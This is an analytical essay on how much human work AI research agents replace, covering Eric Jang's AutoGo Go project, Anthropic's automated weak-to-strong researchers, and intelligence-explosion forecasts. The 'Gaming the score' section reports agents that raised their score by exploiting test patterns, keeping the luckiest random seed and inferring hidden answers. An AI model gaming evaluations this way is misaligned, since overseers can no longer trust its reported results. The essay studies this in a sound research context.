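Eric Jang, who had worked on robotics at Google and 1X Technologies, started AutoGo while on sabbatical. He discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Eric Jang*. His agents were mostly Opus 4.6 and 4.7, two of Anthropic's Claude models. The company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 of computing, of which Jang spent roughly $4,000 on exploration and $3,000 on the final run. He used some of the rest to put the finished program online.

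Exploration therefore took about 57% of the money spent on research and training. The rough estimate for OpenAI Five was four-fifths, but Jang began with a published method. His figures cover only computing. They leave out several months of his own work and presumably the cost of using Claude, since the donation consisted of GPU credits.

Jang wanted to study how far agents could do an AI researcher's job, and writes in *AutoGo*, the page that accompanies the code, that the project "is not really about Go". He chose Go because data takes few resources to generate and feedback comes quickly.

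Jang (2026) wrote a standard command for experiments. When he typed it with a request, Claude did the following:

1. It created a folder labeled with the date and a short title.
2. It wrote a program for the experiment and ran it.
3. It saved the data and figures in the folder.
4. It drew conclusions and wrote a report on what was now known and what was still unclear.

Jang's published prompts show how much he decided himself. In one, he asked for hyperparameters that would still work when the network grew, and he specified the method, the software package, the starting network, the training data, the three settings to tune and a likely range for the batch size. In a looser prompt, he asked Claude to run ten experiments in a row on a network with 10 million weights, choosing each one based on the earlier results. Even there, Jang set the goal (predicting moves accurately), the computing budget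 for each experiment and the number of attempts.

Jang also let agents work overnight. In the morning he read their reports, wrote "a remark or two" and asked for five new investigations. People had long left training loops running while they slept, and he was now doing the same with a small part of the research loop.

### What the 77% win rate measures

AutoGo's best-known result is a 77% win rate against KataGo, the efficient open-source Go program, in what Jang calls its latest stable release. According to his tutorial, Jang evaluated the program on April 6, 2026, over 104 games. It won 42 of 55 as Black and 38 of 49 as White, or 80 in all. That corresponds to a lead of

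400 × log₁₀(80 / 24) = 209 Elo

The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the true win rate probably lies between 69% and 85%. The slide with this result gives the exact version of KataGo but not how much either program searched before each move, which can greatly change a Go program's strength.

A more important caveat is that Jang trained the program he put online against KataGo itself. He used best-response training, in which a program learns only to beat a fixed opponent, much as AlphaStar's exploiters did. A program that beats KataGo after such training may have become better at Go in general, or it may have learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Games against other strong programs would help show which happened.

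At the time of the interview, Jang was still checking whether he could train a strong program tabula rasa. The folder for a training loop that uses only self-play is dated April 26, almost three weeks after the evaluation, so that loop cannot have produced the 77%. Jang's *About AutoGo* describes the program as "trained from self-play" and does not mention training against KataGo. That description may be accurate for a later version. Jang disclosed KataGo's role in the earlier version during the interview, but a visitor who read only the short description would have missed it.

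The same caution applies to the computing figures. Jang's tutorial compares 3,000 GPU-hours for AutoGo with 12,000 for KataGo and 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero, and labels his own results preliminary. AutoGo ran on newer, faster chips, and its total leaves out the computation that produced its opponent. Jang told Dwarkesh that being first always takes much more computing than catching up. He also said that his model needed none of KataGo's special techniques when it started from training against KataGo. He had originally aimed to do without those techniques by studying how performance grows with network size and data, but had not yet managed to.

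### What the agents did and what Jang did

Jang thought the agents were very good at tuning. An agent might notice that the learning signal was weak in one layer and change that layer, or rewrite the code that loaded the data. He compared this to a graduate student's ability to keep trying to improve a performance figure. The agents could also carry out almost any experiment he described. He would name two quantities to plot, and Claude would run the tests, draw the graph, write a report and suggest explanations.

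This covers much of the work that earlier rebuilders did. ELF's team had to find its own value for the exploration constant c because DeepMind's papers omitted it. Jang's published experiment log lists two tests of c on January 15 and another on January 25. Other entries from the same period cover tests of the number of simulations, the random noise and the randomness of move choice. A person still had to decide that the search was worth tuning, but no longer had to set up every test.

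Agents also took over some of the monitoring. Jang had Claude "run the training loop by hand", starting each round of training itself and stopping to comment if the program was becoming unstable. He found this very useful for catching problems early. He also recommends alternating between playing games and training at first, because problems are much harder to trace when both happen at once. Both precautions slow the training loop so that a person or an agent can inspect it.

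In Jang's experience, the agents were not very good at choosing the next experiment within a line of research, and they did not consider whether the whole line made sense. Jang made those decisions. For example, he tried having the search reconsider old positions out of order, which kept the GPUs busier. This worked to some extent, but he judged it too complicated to release.

He often had to find infrastructure bugs too, by asking Claude the right question about a discrepancy. Claude would then investigate and find the answer. The agents could diagnose a problem once somebody had noticed that a result looked wrong. One recent bug involved surrounded stones at the end of a game, a kind of scoring problem that Modern Descartes' team had also encountered.

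Jang made some poor choices himself. Early on, he tried to measure how performance improved with scale while the code that labeled positions still had bugs, and he later realized that he may have been studying bad data. He also says he wasted a lot of time on software for distributing jobs across machines before returning to a simpler method. An agent that spent a week on the wrong question might have done no worse than Jang, but nobody repeated the project with Claude making those choices.

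AutoGo is therefore good evidence that one person with agents can do work that used to take a small team, but weaker evidence of how much the agents contributed, because Jang also had faster chips, published code and a strong opponent to train against. He has some commercial interest in the result, since the AutoGo page invites companies to buy RL environments for this kind of research. But he is an experienced researcher and was open about what failed, which makes his account of the agents' weaknesses more credible.

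### When the experimenter went traveling

Jang's log lists 227 experiments between December 24, 2025, and April 25, 2026. It has 21 entries for December 27, more than most people could set up by hand in a day. The total reached 178 by February 10, but the log has only two entries for the seven weeks from February 11 to the end of March, a gap Jang labels "Eric traveling".

The simplest explanation is that the research loop still depended on Jang. The agents could work overnight, but he had not set them up to work through a seven-week absence. The gap does not prove that they would have failed, since he may have preferred to save the computing credits or may not have tried to keep the project going. The number of entries is also a rough measure of activity, because several later entries are searches for a lower prediction error, and each could include many training runs.

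Such a log is unusual. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not mention abandoned versions, and OpenAI deliberately left the changes it reversed out of its list of changes to OpenAI Five. Jang's log includes debugging sessions, repeated attempts and a "postmortem", because his command created a dated folder each time it ran. Agents make failed experiments easy to record, but they do not automatically record what the person did, and the log does not show how many hours Jang spent reading reports, noticing problems and deciding what to drop.

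### Hundreds of experiments with one score

AutoGo includes a tool called autoresearch, named after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's pattern for automating experiments. An agent changes a program, measures one score, keeps the change if the score improves and tries again. Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days. Simon Willison describes another use of the pattern, in which Claude ran 90 experiments to write efficient code for a language model too large for the computer's memory.

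This works best when a test is quick and the score is what people actually want. Speed is a good example, provided that the output stays correct, since a faster program is simply faster. In machine learning, scores are noisier. Suppose that none of 700 changes has any real effect, and that each has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The agent will still find

700 × 0.05 = 35

apparent improvements. It needs to repeat the promising tests with new random seeds or on new data, for the same reason that a researcher should not report the best of ten runs. The illustration doesn't mean that Karpathy's improvements were illusory, but the number of experiments says little about how many discoveries an agent has made.

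Improvements that work on their own may also help less, or even do harm, when combined. Patel told Jang he had heard rumors of AI labs where separately developed ideas interacted badly and ruined a training run. Jang suspects that many techniques for saving computation are partly redundant, so using two may help little more than using one. When many agents work in parallel, somebody has to test their improvements together.

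### Anthropic's automated researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave agents the harder problem of finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

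Here "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

| | Two of the researchers | Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents |
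|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 days | 5 days, or 800 agent-hours in total |
| Work | tuned four existing methods | devised, tested and combined methods |
| Best PGR | 0.23 | 0.97 |

The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and access to Claude, or $22 an hour. Each agent had its own workspace but could share code and post findings on a forum. The agents succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

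The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent methods while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this made the final test more like practice material, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh data.

### What the researchers had to provide

Wen and colleagues describe the agents as autonomous, and for the 800 hours of experiments this seems fair. Before that, people had done a good deal of work:

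- They chose a problem whose solutions a program could score.
- They picked two small models with a large gap between them, so that one training run took under two hours.
- They built three sets of test questions and tried to remove patterns that would give the answers away.
- They supplied working versions of the older methods, tools for training models and a separate server for scoring.
- They gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to explore.

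Assigning directions made a large difference. Without them, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model learn from its own predictions. With them, the agents explored more widely, improved faster and reached a higher final score. This agrees with Jang's observation that agents need help choosing lines of research, but here the researchers only had to write down some starting points once and did not have to supervise each experiment.

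More detailed instructions made the agents' results worse. In preliminary trials, a fixed sequence of steps worked worse than letting agents organize their own work, because it pushed them into full-scale training before they had tested an idea on a small scale. Giving them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had generated in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions. Wen and colleagues learned this over many development runs, in which people experimented repeatedly to find out how the agents should do research. The paper does not report how many hours that took, or how long the team spent building the tests.

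### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the test questions. In an extreme case, an agent repeatedly trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out some hidden answers from changes in their score. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher's judgments unnecessary.

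None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They patched the tests, and the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The team used the chat task for the main experiment because it was the hardest of the three to exploit, and kept the mathematics and programming tasks to check whether the methods worked elsewhere.

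In those checks, the best method worked on both mathematics and programming, while another helped only with mathematics. The team also tried one of the agents' best-scoring methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's judgments. Still, the agents' methods depended partly on the models and data used to develop them, as also happens when people tune an algorithm on one benchmark.

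Human work had shifted from running experiments to designing the test and checking what a high score meant. Wen and colleagues call evaluation design the new bottleneck. They spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. However, they expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce methods that are hard for people to verify.

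### Research taste or variety?

Researchers often call the ability to pick promising questions "taste". Jang considers the models he used weak at this. Wen and colleagues are less sure that agents need it. They argue that trying a wide variety of directions may do just as well if the only measure of taste is whether the chosen direction works. In their experiment, some elegant ideas did worse than simple ones.

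Both views fit the evidence, because the time lost to a wrong choice differed. At Anthropic, an agent could test an idea in a couple of hours and a program scored it immediately, so a bad idea wasted little time. A Go program may take days to train, and a disappointing result may come from a bug, bad data or the idea itself. Choosing well helps more when tests take longer and their results are harder to interpret. If OpenAI had tried a variety of ideas on the main Dota 2 run instead of relying on judgment, each bad idea could have wasted weeks of training.

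Models might also learn to choose good research ideas. Jang suggests training agents on small research tasks, such as predicting how much a change will improve a Go program, then checking the predictions against actual games. This is hard because some good ideas take years to show results. He gives the example of deep learning, whose supporters had to persist for decades while others told them it was a bad idea.

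Agents do much worse on some other research problems. In ResearchGym, a test of agents on AI research tasks, agents improved on the existing baselines in only 1 of 15 evaluations. With so few evaluations, the true success rate could be as high as about 30%, but that is still far from Anthropic's result. The two results are compatible because Wen and colleagues picked a problem that suited agents and gave nine of them 800 hours and unlimited scoring. ResearchGym, like the other trials so far, used models from early 2026 or before.

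### Which limits have moved

In July, MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) described a trial suggesting that engineering problems were becoming less of an obstacle for AI agents than choosing experiments. Before the agents began writing research papers, the study's coauthors recorded their predictions. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but this never happened. Their median estimates were a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept" from reviewers and a 60% chance that the agents would find something minor that interested the original researchers. According to MINT Research, both estimates held up.

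The choice of experiments drew the harshest criticism. David Africa, a reviewer quoted by MINT Research, found the agents' experiments and methods "bizarre" and difficult to follow. The coauthors disagreed about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or a tendency to stick to an early belief. Jang saw similar behavior when agents continued a line of research without questioning it.

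More recent models have made progress on at least one part of this problem. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a test in which an agent must work out how an unknown material conducts heat. The agent gets a simulator and the result of one heating experiment, and may design four more. It must then report three properties of the sample, each with a margin of error, and predict a measurement it is not allowed to make.

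The agent does not know whether the simulator is accurate. The simulator may be too coarse, or may leave out something physical, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides. It may also be fine, and the data uninformative. An agent that assumes the simulator is right can keep adjusting its estimates and still get the wrong answer. To succeed, it has to question that assumption and design an experiment that would expose the problem.

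When the simulator left out real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings. Those models are newer than the ones Jang used, so the ability to detect a faulty assumption appears to have improved within 2026, as he had thought it might. An agent with this ability might catch some of the bugs that Jang had to point out to Claude.

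In the heat test, the agent is still given a question and limited to four experiments, and its result can be checked against a correct answer. Jang had no set question, experiment limit or correct answer when he decided to abandon a line of work. He had to judge whether weeks of further effort would be worthwhile, with no program to score the decision, and he could not find out what the abandoned experiments would have shown.

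## What the cases share and where they differ

In the AutoGo project, Jang chose the lines of research and left much of the rest to Claude. Most earlier teams did nearly everything themselves, and those that used a program for some of the work gave it different parts. The table shows who did each of the seven kinds of labor for seven systems. "None used" means the system did not imitate records of people doing the task. "Not reported" means the team has not published who did the work.

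| System | Task and environment | Rewards and scripts | Human data | Algorithm and network | Tuning | Watching runs | Judging results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | people | people | none used | people | both | not reported | both |
| OpenAI Five | people | people | people | people | people | people | both |
| AlphaStar | people | people | people | people | people | program | both |
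| AlphaChip | people | people | none used | people | people | people | people |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | people | people | people | people | not reported | people | people |
| OpenAI's robot hand | both | people | none used | people | people | people | people |
| AutoGo | both | people | program | both | both | both | both |

People set the rewards in all seven cases and designed nearly all of the algorithms. AutoGo is only a modest exception. Jang had Claude write code for it, including the data structure for the search tree, but took the method from published work. DiscoRL, which is not in the table, is a larger exception because a program found its learning rule.

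Some entries leave out a good deal. AlphaStar's entry for watching runs is "program" because a coordinating program reset the exploiters, but people may have watched as well. For AlphaStar's final test, Vinyals and colleagues picked three stages of training to evaluate, and Blizzard's matchmaking system picked the opponents and maps. AlphaChip's entry for watching runs is based on the outside testers in San Diego, who had to restart failed runs. OpenAI Five used human data only for its item lists. In AutoGo, the program KataGo provided the strong play that the first AlphaGo had taken from human games.

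### One-off and recurring labor

If a method takes F hours to develop and each new task takes another r hours, then n tasks take

F + r × n

hours in total. Suppose F is 1,000 and r is 20. With one task, the recurring part is 2% of the labor. With 50 tasks it is half, and with 200 tasks it is 80%. A paper about one famous result describes a single task, so it gives little idea of how much work the method would need in wide use.

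Whether human labor recurs depends on the task as well as the method. Tuning AlphaGo Zero's search was largely one-off work, since AlphaZero's team did not repeat it for chess or shogi. OpenAI also reused its Dota 2 reward function, along with the rest of the code, to train Rerun. But Dota 2 and the team's plans for it kept changing, so Berner and colleagues performed a surgery about every two weeks. They see little need for surgery when the environment is finished and well understood from the start.

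AlphaChip needs a training run and someone to choose a layout for each new block of a chip. People have to keep finding harder problems for language models like R1-Zero.

Programs have taken over several jobs that people first did by hand. OpenAI's engineers spent months adjusting the robot hand's simulation before they wrote a program to do it. The people who rebuilt AlphaGo in earlier years ran the kinds of tests that Jang's agents now set up. People write such a program once instead of repeating the work, as long as new tasks are similar enough that nobody has to rewrite it.

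Other labor shifted to different people or to different stages of development. Dota 2 players must decide which items to buy, and StarCraft players must decide what to build and in what order. Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers wrote rules for these decisions, while DeepMind's trained AlphaStar with statistics from human replays. The human knowledge in AlphaStar's openings therefore came from thousands of players who did not work for DeepMind. R1-Zero needed a large supply of problems with checkable answers and a base model trained on human writing, but no worked examples of reasoning.

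Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains why reinforcement learning systems need more human input outside games. Chess has exact rules and a clear goal, but somebody has to write a goal for a self-driving car that covers speed, traffic law and the value of human life. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the magazine that skill at writing such goals is one thing that distinguishes great machine learning researchers from average ones.

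The car also has to be trained in a realistic environment. Chelsea Finn, who was training robot arms at Berkeley, said that the successes in games had all come from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn basic physics in a simulator, but not enough about touch to screw on a bottle cap. OpenAI later got around part of this problem by training its robot hand in varied simulations.

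### Why papers don't reveal the hours

Nobody appears to have published how many hours of human work went into any of these systems. Author lists, compute totals and lists of changes are only partial substitutes.

The Dota 2 paper has 25 authors, but its statement of contributions credits 11 of them with the earlier one-against-one program and not with OpenAI Five. The author list also leaves out people whom the acknowledgments thank for item guides and for a strategy of saving gold for buyback. Even a complete and accurate list would not show how much time each person spent. The 14 people who developed and trained OpenAI Five would have spent 140 person-months on it if they had worked full time for ten months, but only 35 if each had spent a quarter of their time on it.

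Compute totals can be even more misleading, because people often use computation to save labor, or the reverse. An automatic tuner runs more tests to reduce engineers' work, whereas surgery took engineers' time but avoided months of retraining. Berner and colleagues also based their total on a simplified history of the run that leaves out some crashes and restarts. They estimate that this adds no more than 5% to the error, but a crash that wastes little computation can still take an engineer hours to fix.

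Lists of changes usually omit failures. While debugging a failed surgery, a member of the Dota 2 team found that the network played better with 128 of its weights set to zero, winning about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Those weights were left over from a brief, abandoned experiment with the team spirit setting. The paper describes this in its appendix of bloopers, but its list of changes includes neither the failed surgery nor the experiment.

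A long list of design choices can also make the work involved seem greater than it was. Berner and colleagues say they settled many details, including some large ones, "for historical reasons" or after preliminary tests.

Whole projects may go unreported. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) suspects that DeepMind tried its earlier Atari-playing program on Go, failed, and did not publish the result. He reasons that it would have been easy to try, but that is not enough to show that anyone did.

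To know the hours, a team would have to record them as it worked, which even Jang's detailed log of experiments does not do.

### Sutton, Brooks and Marcus on built-in design

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AI systems will continue to need so much human design. Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that much of it is temporary, based on the history of AI research in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

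Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computing. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing becomes available, but researchers tend to work as if the amount were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Built-in knowledge does help at first, but progress later stalls, and a more general method that relies on large amounts of search or learning overtakes the program. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, for instance, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that people should build in only "meta-methods", general procedures that let a program find the structure of the world on its own.

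KataGo's results give a rough idea of how temporary such an advantage might be. Its knowledge of Go made training about 2.6 times faster. If the computing available for a given price doubles every two years, it takes

2 × log₂(2.6) = 2.8 years

to make up the difference. Jang told Dwarkesh that he suspects the benefit of techniques like KataGo's is "transitory", though his own program, trained against KataGo, is weak evidence for this.

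Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people's work had shifted to other tasks. For example, people built convolution into the networks that label images, which lets them recognize an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks thinks training would be many times more expensive if a network had to learn this itself. People also design the rest of the network, and assemble and label the training images. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out and say that AI succeeds without people. He thinks a fair comparison would count everything a method uses, including human ingenuity, computing and energy.

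Brooks also doubted that computing would keep getting cheaper so quickly. He wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to 20. With a 20-year doubling time, KataGo's advantage would last about 28 years instead of 2.8.

Marcus had criticized the claims about AlphaGo Zero in January 2018, more than a year before Sutton's essay. He describes the abilities of any person, animal or machine as

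cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and very little a. In AlphaGo Zero, he counts tree search and convolution as built-in structure, along with the rules, board and symmetries that DeepMind's own paper lists. Ten of the paper's 17 authors had also worked on the first AlphaGo, and one was the former European champion Fan Hui.

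DeepMind's Atari program was closer to a blank slate, with no tree search and no built-in rules. Marcus assumes this program could not have mastered Go and infers that AlphaGo Zero succeeded partly because of its additional structure. He acknowledges that nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problems.

### What they disagree about

Some of the dispute comes from different definitions. By "human knowledge", Silver and colleagues meant knowledge of Go, while Marcus also counts general techniques such as tree search. But Sutton names search as one of the two general methods people should rely on, so the continued use of tree search in strong Go programs isn't evidence for either Marcus or Sutton.

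Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, and he leaves it to people to design the meta-methods, so his view is consistent with people doing a lot of work on general algorithms. The disagreement is over knowledge of particular tasks. Sutton sees it as an aid that later systems can do without. Marcus expects different kinds of tasks to keep needing different built-in structures, and Brooks expects that removing one kind of human work will create another.

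One test is whether a later system dropped some piece of human design and did at least as well. Go provides the best evidence for Sutton. DeepMind's programs became stronger as the team dropped human games, hand-designed features, rollouts and then board symmetries, which are on Marcus's list. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, searched using a model of the game it had learned instead of the rules.

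OpenAI Five supports Sutton's argument to a lesser extent, because the penalty for heroes who left their assigned part of the map turned out to help little. Berner and colleagues also believe that the program could eventually have played better without its scripts, but it still used some of them when it beat the world champions.

The StarCraft case supports Marcus and Brooks, since AlphaStar's training failed without human games and DeepMind itself considered prior knowledge practically indispensable. R1-Zero partly supports Sutton because it needed no worked examples, but its dependence on human writing and training tasks is the kind of shift that Brooks described.

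The chip dispute is harder to classify. Simulated annealing, which did better than AlphaChip in most public tests, is a general search method of the kind Sutton recommends. But Cadence's commercial program did well with very little computation, presumably because of years of specialized engineering.

If a system succeeds without a component, that component was unnecessary, but if it fails, the reason may only be that nobody has used enough computing yet. AlphaStar's experiment without human data was short, so the evidence from StarCraft that human knowledge is a lasting requirement is weaker than the evidence from Go that the need can be temporary.

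So far, it has been easier to remove human knowledge of how to do a task from these systems than to remove the human work of defining the task. Several of the seven teams used no human examples, but all seven relied on people to specify what the system should achieve. Sutton's historical examples are mostly about knowledge of how to do a task, so he can be right about them while Brooks is right that people still have to do other work. Jang expects computing to matter most in the long run, but thinks researchers still have to judge how much it can do for them at any given time.

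Brooks's proposal to compare total costs would be a better way to find out whether human work has shrunk or only moved. Nobody can make that comparison for these systems yet because the teams did not publish the hours it requires.

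## What this implies for forecasts of faster AI research

Some researchers expect AI progress to speed up enormously once programs can do everything people now do in AI research. The teams described so far spent months tuning, debugging, restarting runs and deciding what to try next, and a program that took over this work could save a lot of time. The amount saved depends on how much of a project this work takes up, and on whether research gets harder faster than the automated researchers improve.

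### The software feedback loop

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research and development (R&D). To isolate the effect of research, they assume the supply of chips then stops growing. The systems can still improve AI software, which here includes training methods, data and network designs. Better software lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who then improve the software further.

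Progress need not accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers each further doubling takes:

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
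|---|---|---|
| Progress slows down | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three rows. In the last one, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the times add up to

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

at which point the software would be infinitely good. Physical limits would slow it down before then, but Eth and Davidson see no reason to think those limits are close.

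They summarize the condition in one number, r, which is how many times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of the software then takes

2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the previous one. If r is 1, the pace is steady. If r is 0.7, a doubling that takes a month is followed by doublings of 41, 55 and 74 days. If r is 3, the next ones take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

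To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. This gives about 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for the fixed supply of chips, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 0.5 and 2. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

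Davidson and Houlden use a median r of 1.2 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress. Their model assumes that nobody pauses to understand the results, check that they are safe or assess legal risks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes faster progress. In it, programs that can do all the coding make AI research about five times as fast, and later programs that match the best human researchers at everything make it about 25 times as fast. Kokotajlo's team thinks people without AI help would need about five years to get from the first kind of program to the second. Davidson and Houlden think there is roughly a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion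 faster than the scenario's median.

Unreported labor can distort the data behind such estimates. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of skill at Dota 2 halved every 25 days, by far the fastest rate on their list. This figure probably comes from comparing OpenAI Five with Rerun, since a fivefold saving in two months is a halving about every 26 days. If so, it leaves out the ten months in which people found Rerun's recipe. Over the whole year from June 2018, the same saving would be a halving about every five months. Eth and Davidson call the estimates for games rough and give more weight to language models, so their conclusion does not depend on the Dota 2 figure. But estimates of r also use the number of researchers to measure effort, and that number is a poor measure of how much work they did.

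### AlphaGo Zero in the debate over rapid progress

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI system could quickly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought that capable AI would need much accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts, supplied by many companies.

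In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this view. The program played better than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge, and one laboratory built it with a fairly simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far surpassing all of them. Yudkowsky writes that none of this required a program that improves its own design, so progress might be faster still once such programs exist.

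Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like the methods computers use to sort lists. Such tools have long been superhuman at particular tasks. He thought most practical problems need complicated combinations of tools, and that finding one more is weak evidence about whether a few simple tools will ever be enough. The best evidence, in his view, would be how complex the strongest broad systems are.

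The engineering history supports Yudkowsky on the value of design, since changes to the network made AlphaGo much stronger. But people made those changes. AlphaGo Zero's training loop could improve its network's weights, but it could not merge two networks into one or drop rollouts. The two years of rapid progress are therefore much stronger evidence of how fast a skilled human team can move when a method works than of how fast a program could improve its own design.

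Yudkowsky also suggested that other groups might be unable to copy AlphaGo Zero because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise. Facebook's version was beating professionals about six months after the paper appeared, so DeepMind's lead was short.

Today's strongest general-purpose systems are language models, and they give both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. One network can handle law, programming and mathematics, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But AI companies also buy training tasks from an industry of suppliers, which looks more like Hanson's prediction.

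### The bottleneck formula

The argument from self-play is weaker because people work in the research loop, but much of their work could be automated. Jang's agents could already do much of the tuning, testing and monitoring in early 2026, although they were weak at choosing experiments.

Suppose a share p of a project's time becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

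Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 1.8. Making coding a thousand times as fast raises this only to 2.0. If AI instead learns to do other parts of the work, so that tasks taking 90% of the original time become ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of 5.3.

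Making AI cheaper or faster therefore has less effect than making it able to do more kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model in which greater efficiency produces more AI research from the same amount of computing, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic found that human code review became the constraint as its Claude models wrote more of the code.

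### How much time OpenAI could have saved on Dota 2

OpenAI Five is one of the few projects with dates detailed enough to apply the formula to. Its main run took 296 calendar days, of which 180 count as training. If automation had eliminated the other 116 days, or 39% of the total, the run would have taken 180 days, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If the team had known the final recipe at the start, it could have gone straight to a run like Rerun, which took about 55 days.

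| Assumption | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 296 | 1 |
| Half of the time outside training disappears | 238 | 1.2 |
| All of the time outside training disappears | 180 | 1.6 |
| The final recipe is known at the start | 55 | 5.4 |

The figure of 1.6 is based on the assumptions that training cannot go any faster and that all 116 days were avoidable. Berner and colleagues attribute the gap to restarts and reverts, so the computers probably spent much of it on training that the team later threw away, rather than sitting idle while people thought. An AI researcher that decided instantly but made the same mistakes would have had to run that training too. If it took up half of the 116 days, instant decisions would have given a speed-up of only 1.2, and reaching 1.6 would also have required better judgment.

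The figure of 5.4 assumes that researchers could have prepared the final version in June 2018, but nobody could have known what it would require, because Valve kept updating Dota 2 during the project. Most of the benefit would have come from avoiding training on outdated networks and game versions, which has little to do with how fast researchers work.

Neither figure is a strict upper limit. Rerun used less computation per day than OpenAI Five. If adding machines shortened training in proportion, Rerun might have taken about 35 days at OpenAI Five's average rate, which would raise the factor of 5.4 to roughly 8. The starting date has an even larger effect. Counting from March 2017, when OpenAI's earlier one-against-one program produced its first results, gives a factor of about 14.

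Other projects allow a similar calculation for computing instead of time. The largest run in the study by Khatri and colleagues used at most a quarter of their GPU-hours, so knowing the best recipe in advance would have reduced their computing by a factor of at least 4. For AutoGo the factor is 2.3.

These results suggest that removing human delays from a project like OpenAI Five would speed it up by much less than the fivefold gain that *AI 2027* expects from automated coding. A larger gain would require AI that avoids failed runs or makes training faster. Dota 2 may understate the gain possible in other projects, since the team made most of its changes one after another on a single large run. People's working time may account for a larger share of the total time in projects with many small experiments.

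### Whether computing limits the gain

The formula also treats training time as fixed, although a successful research program would shorten it. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month training run. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a system ten times as large in a third of the time. If every generation trains a little faster than the last, training time delays the feedback loop but doesn't stop it.

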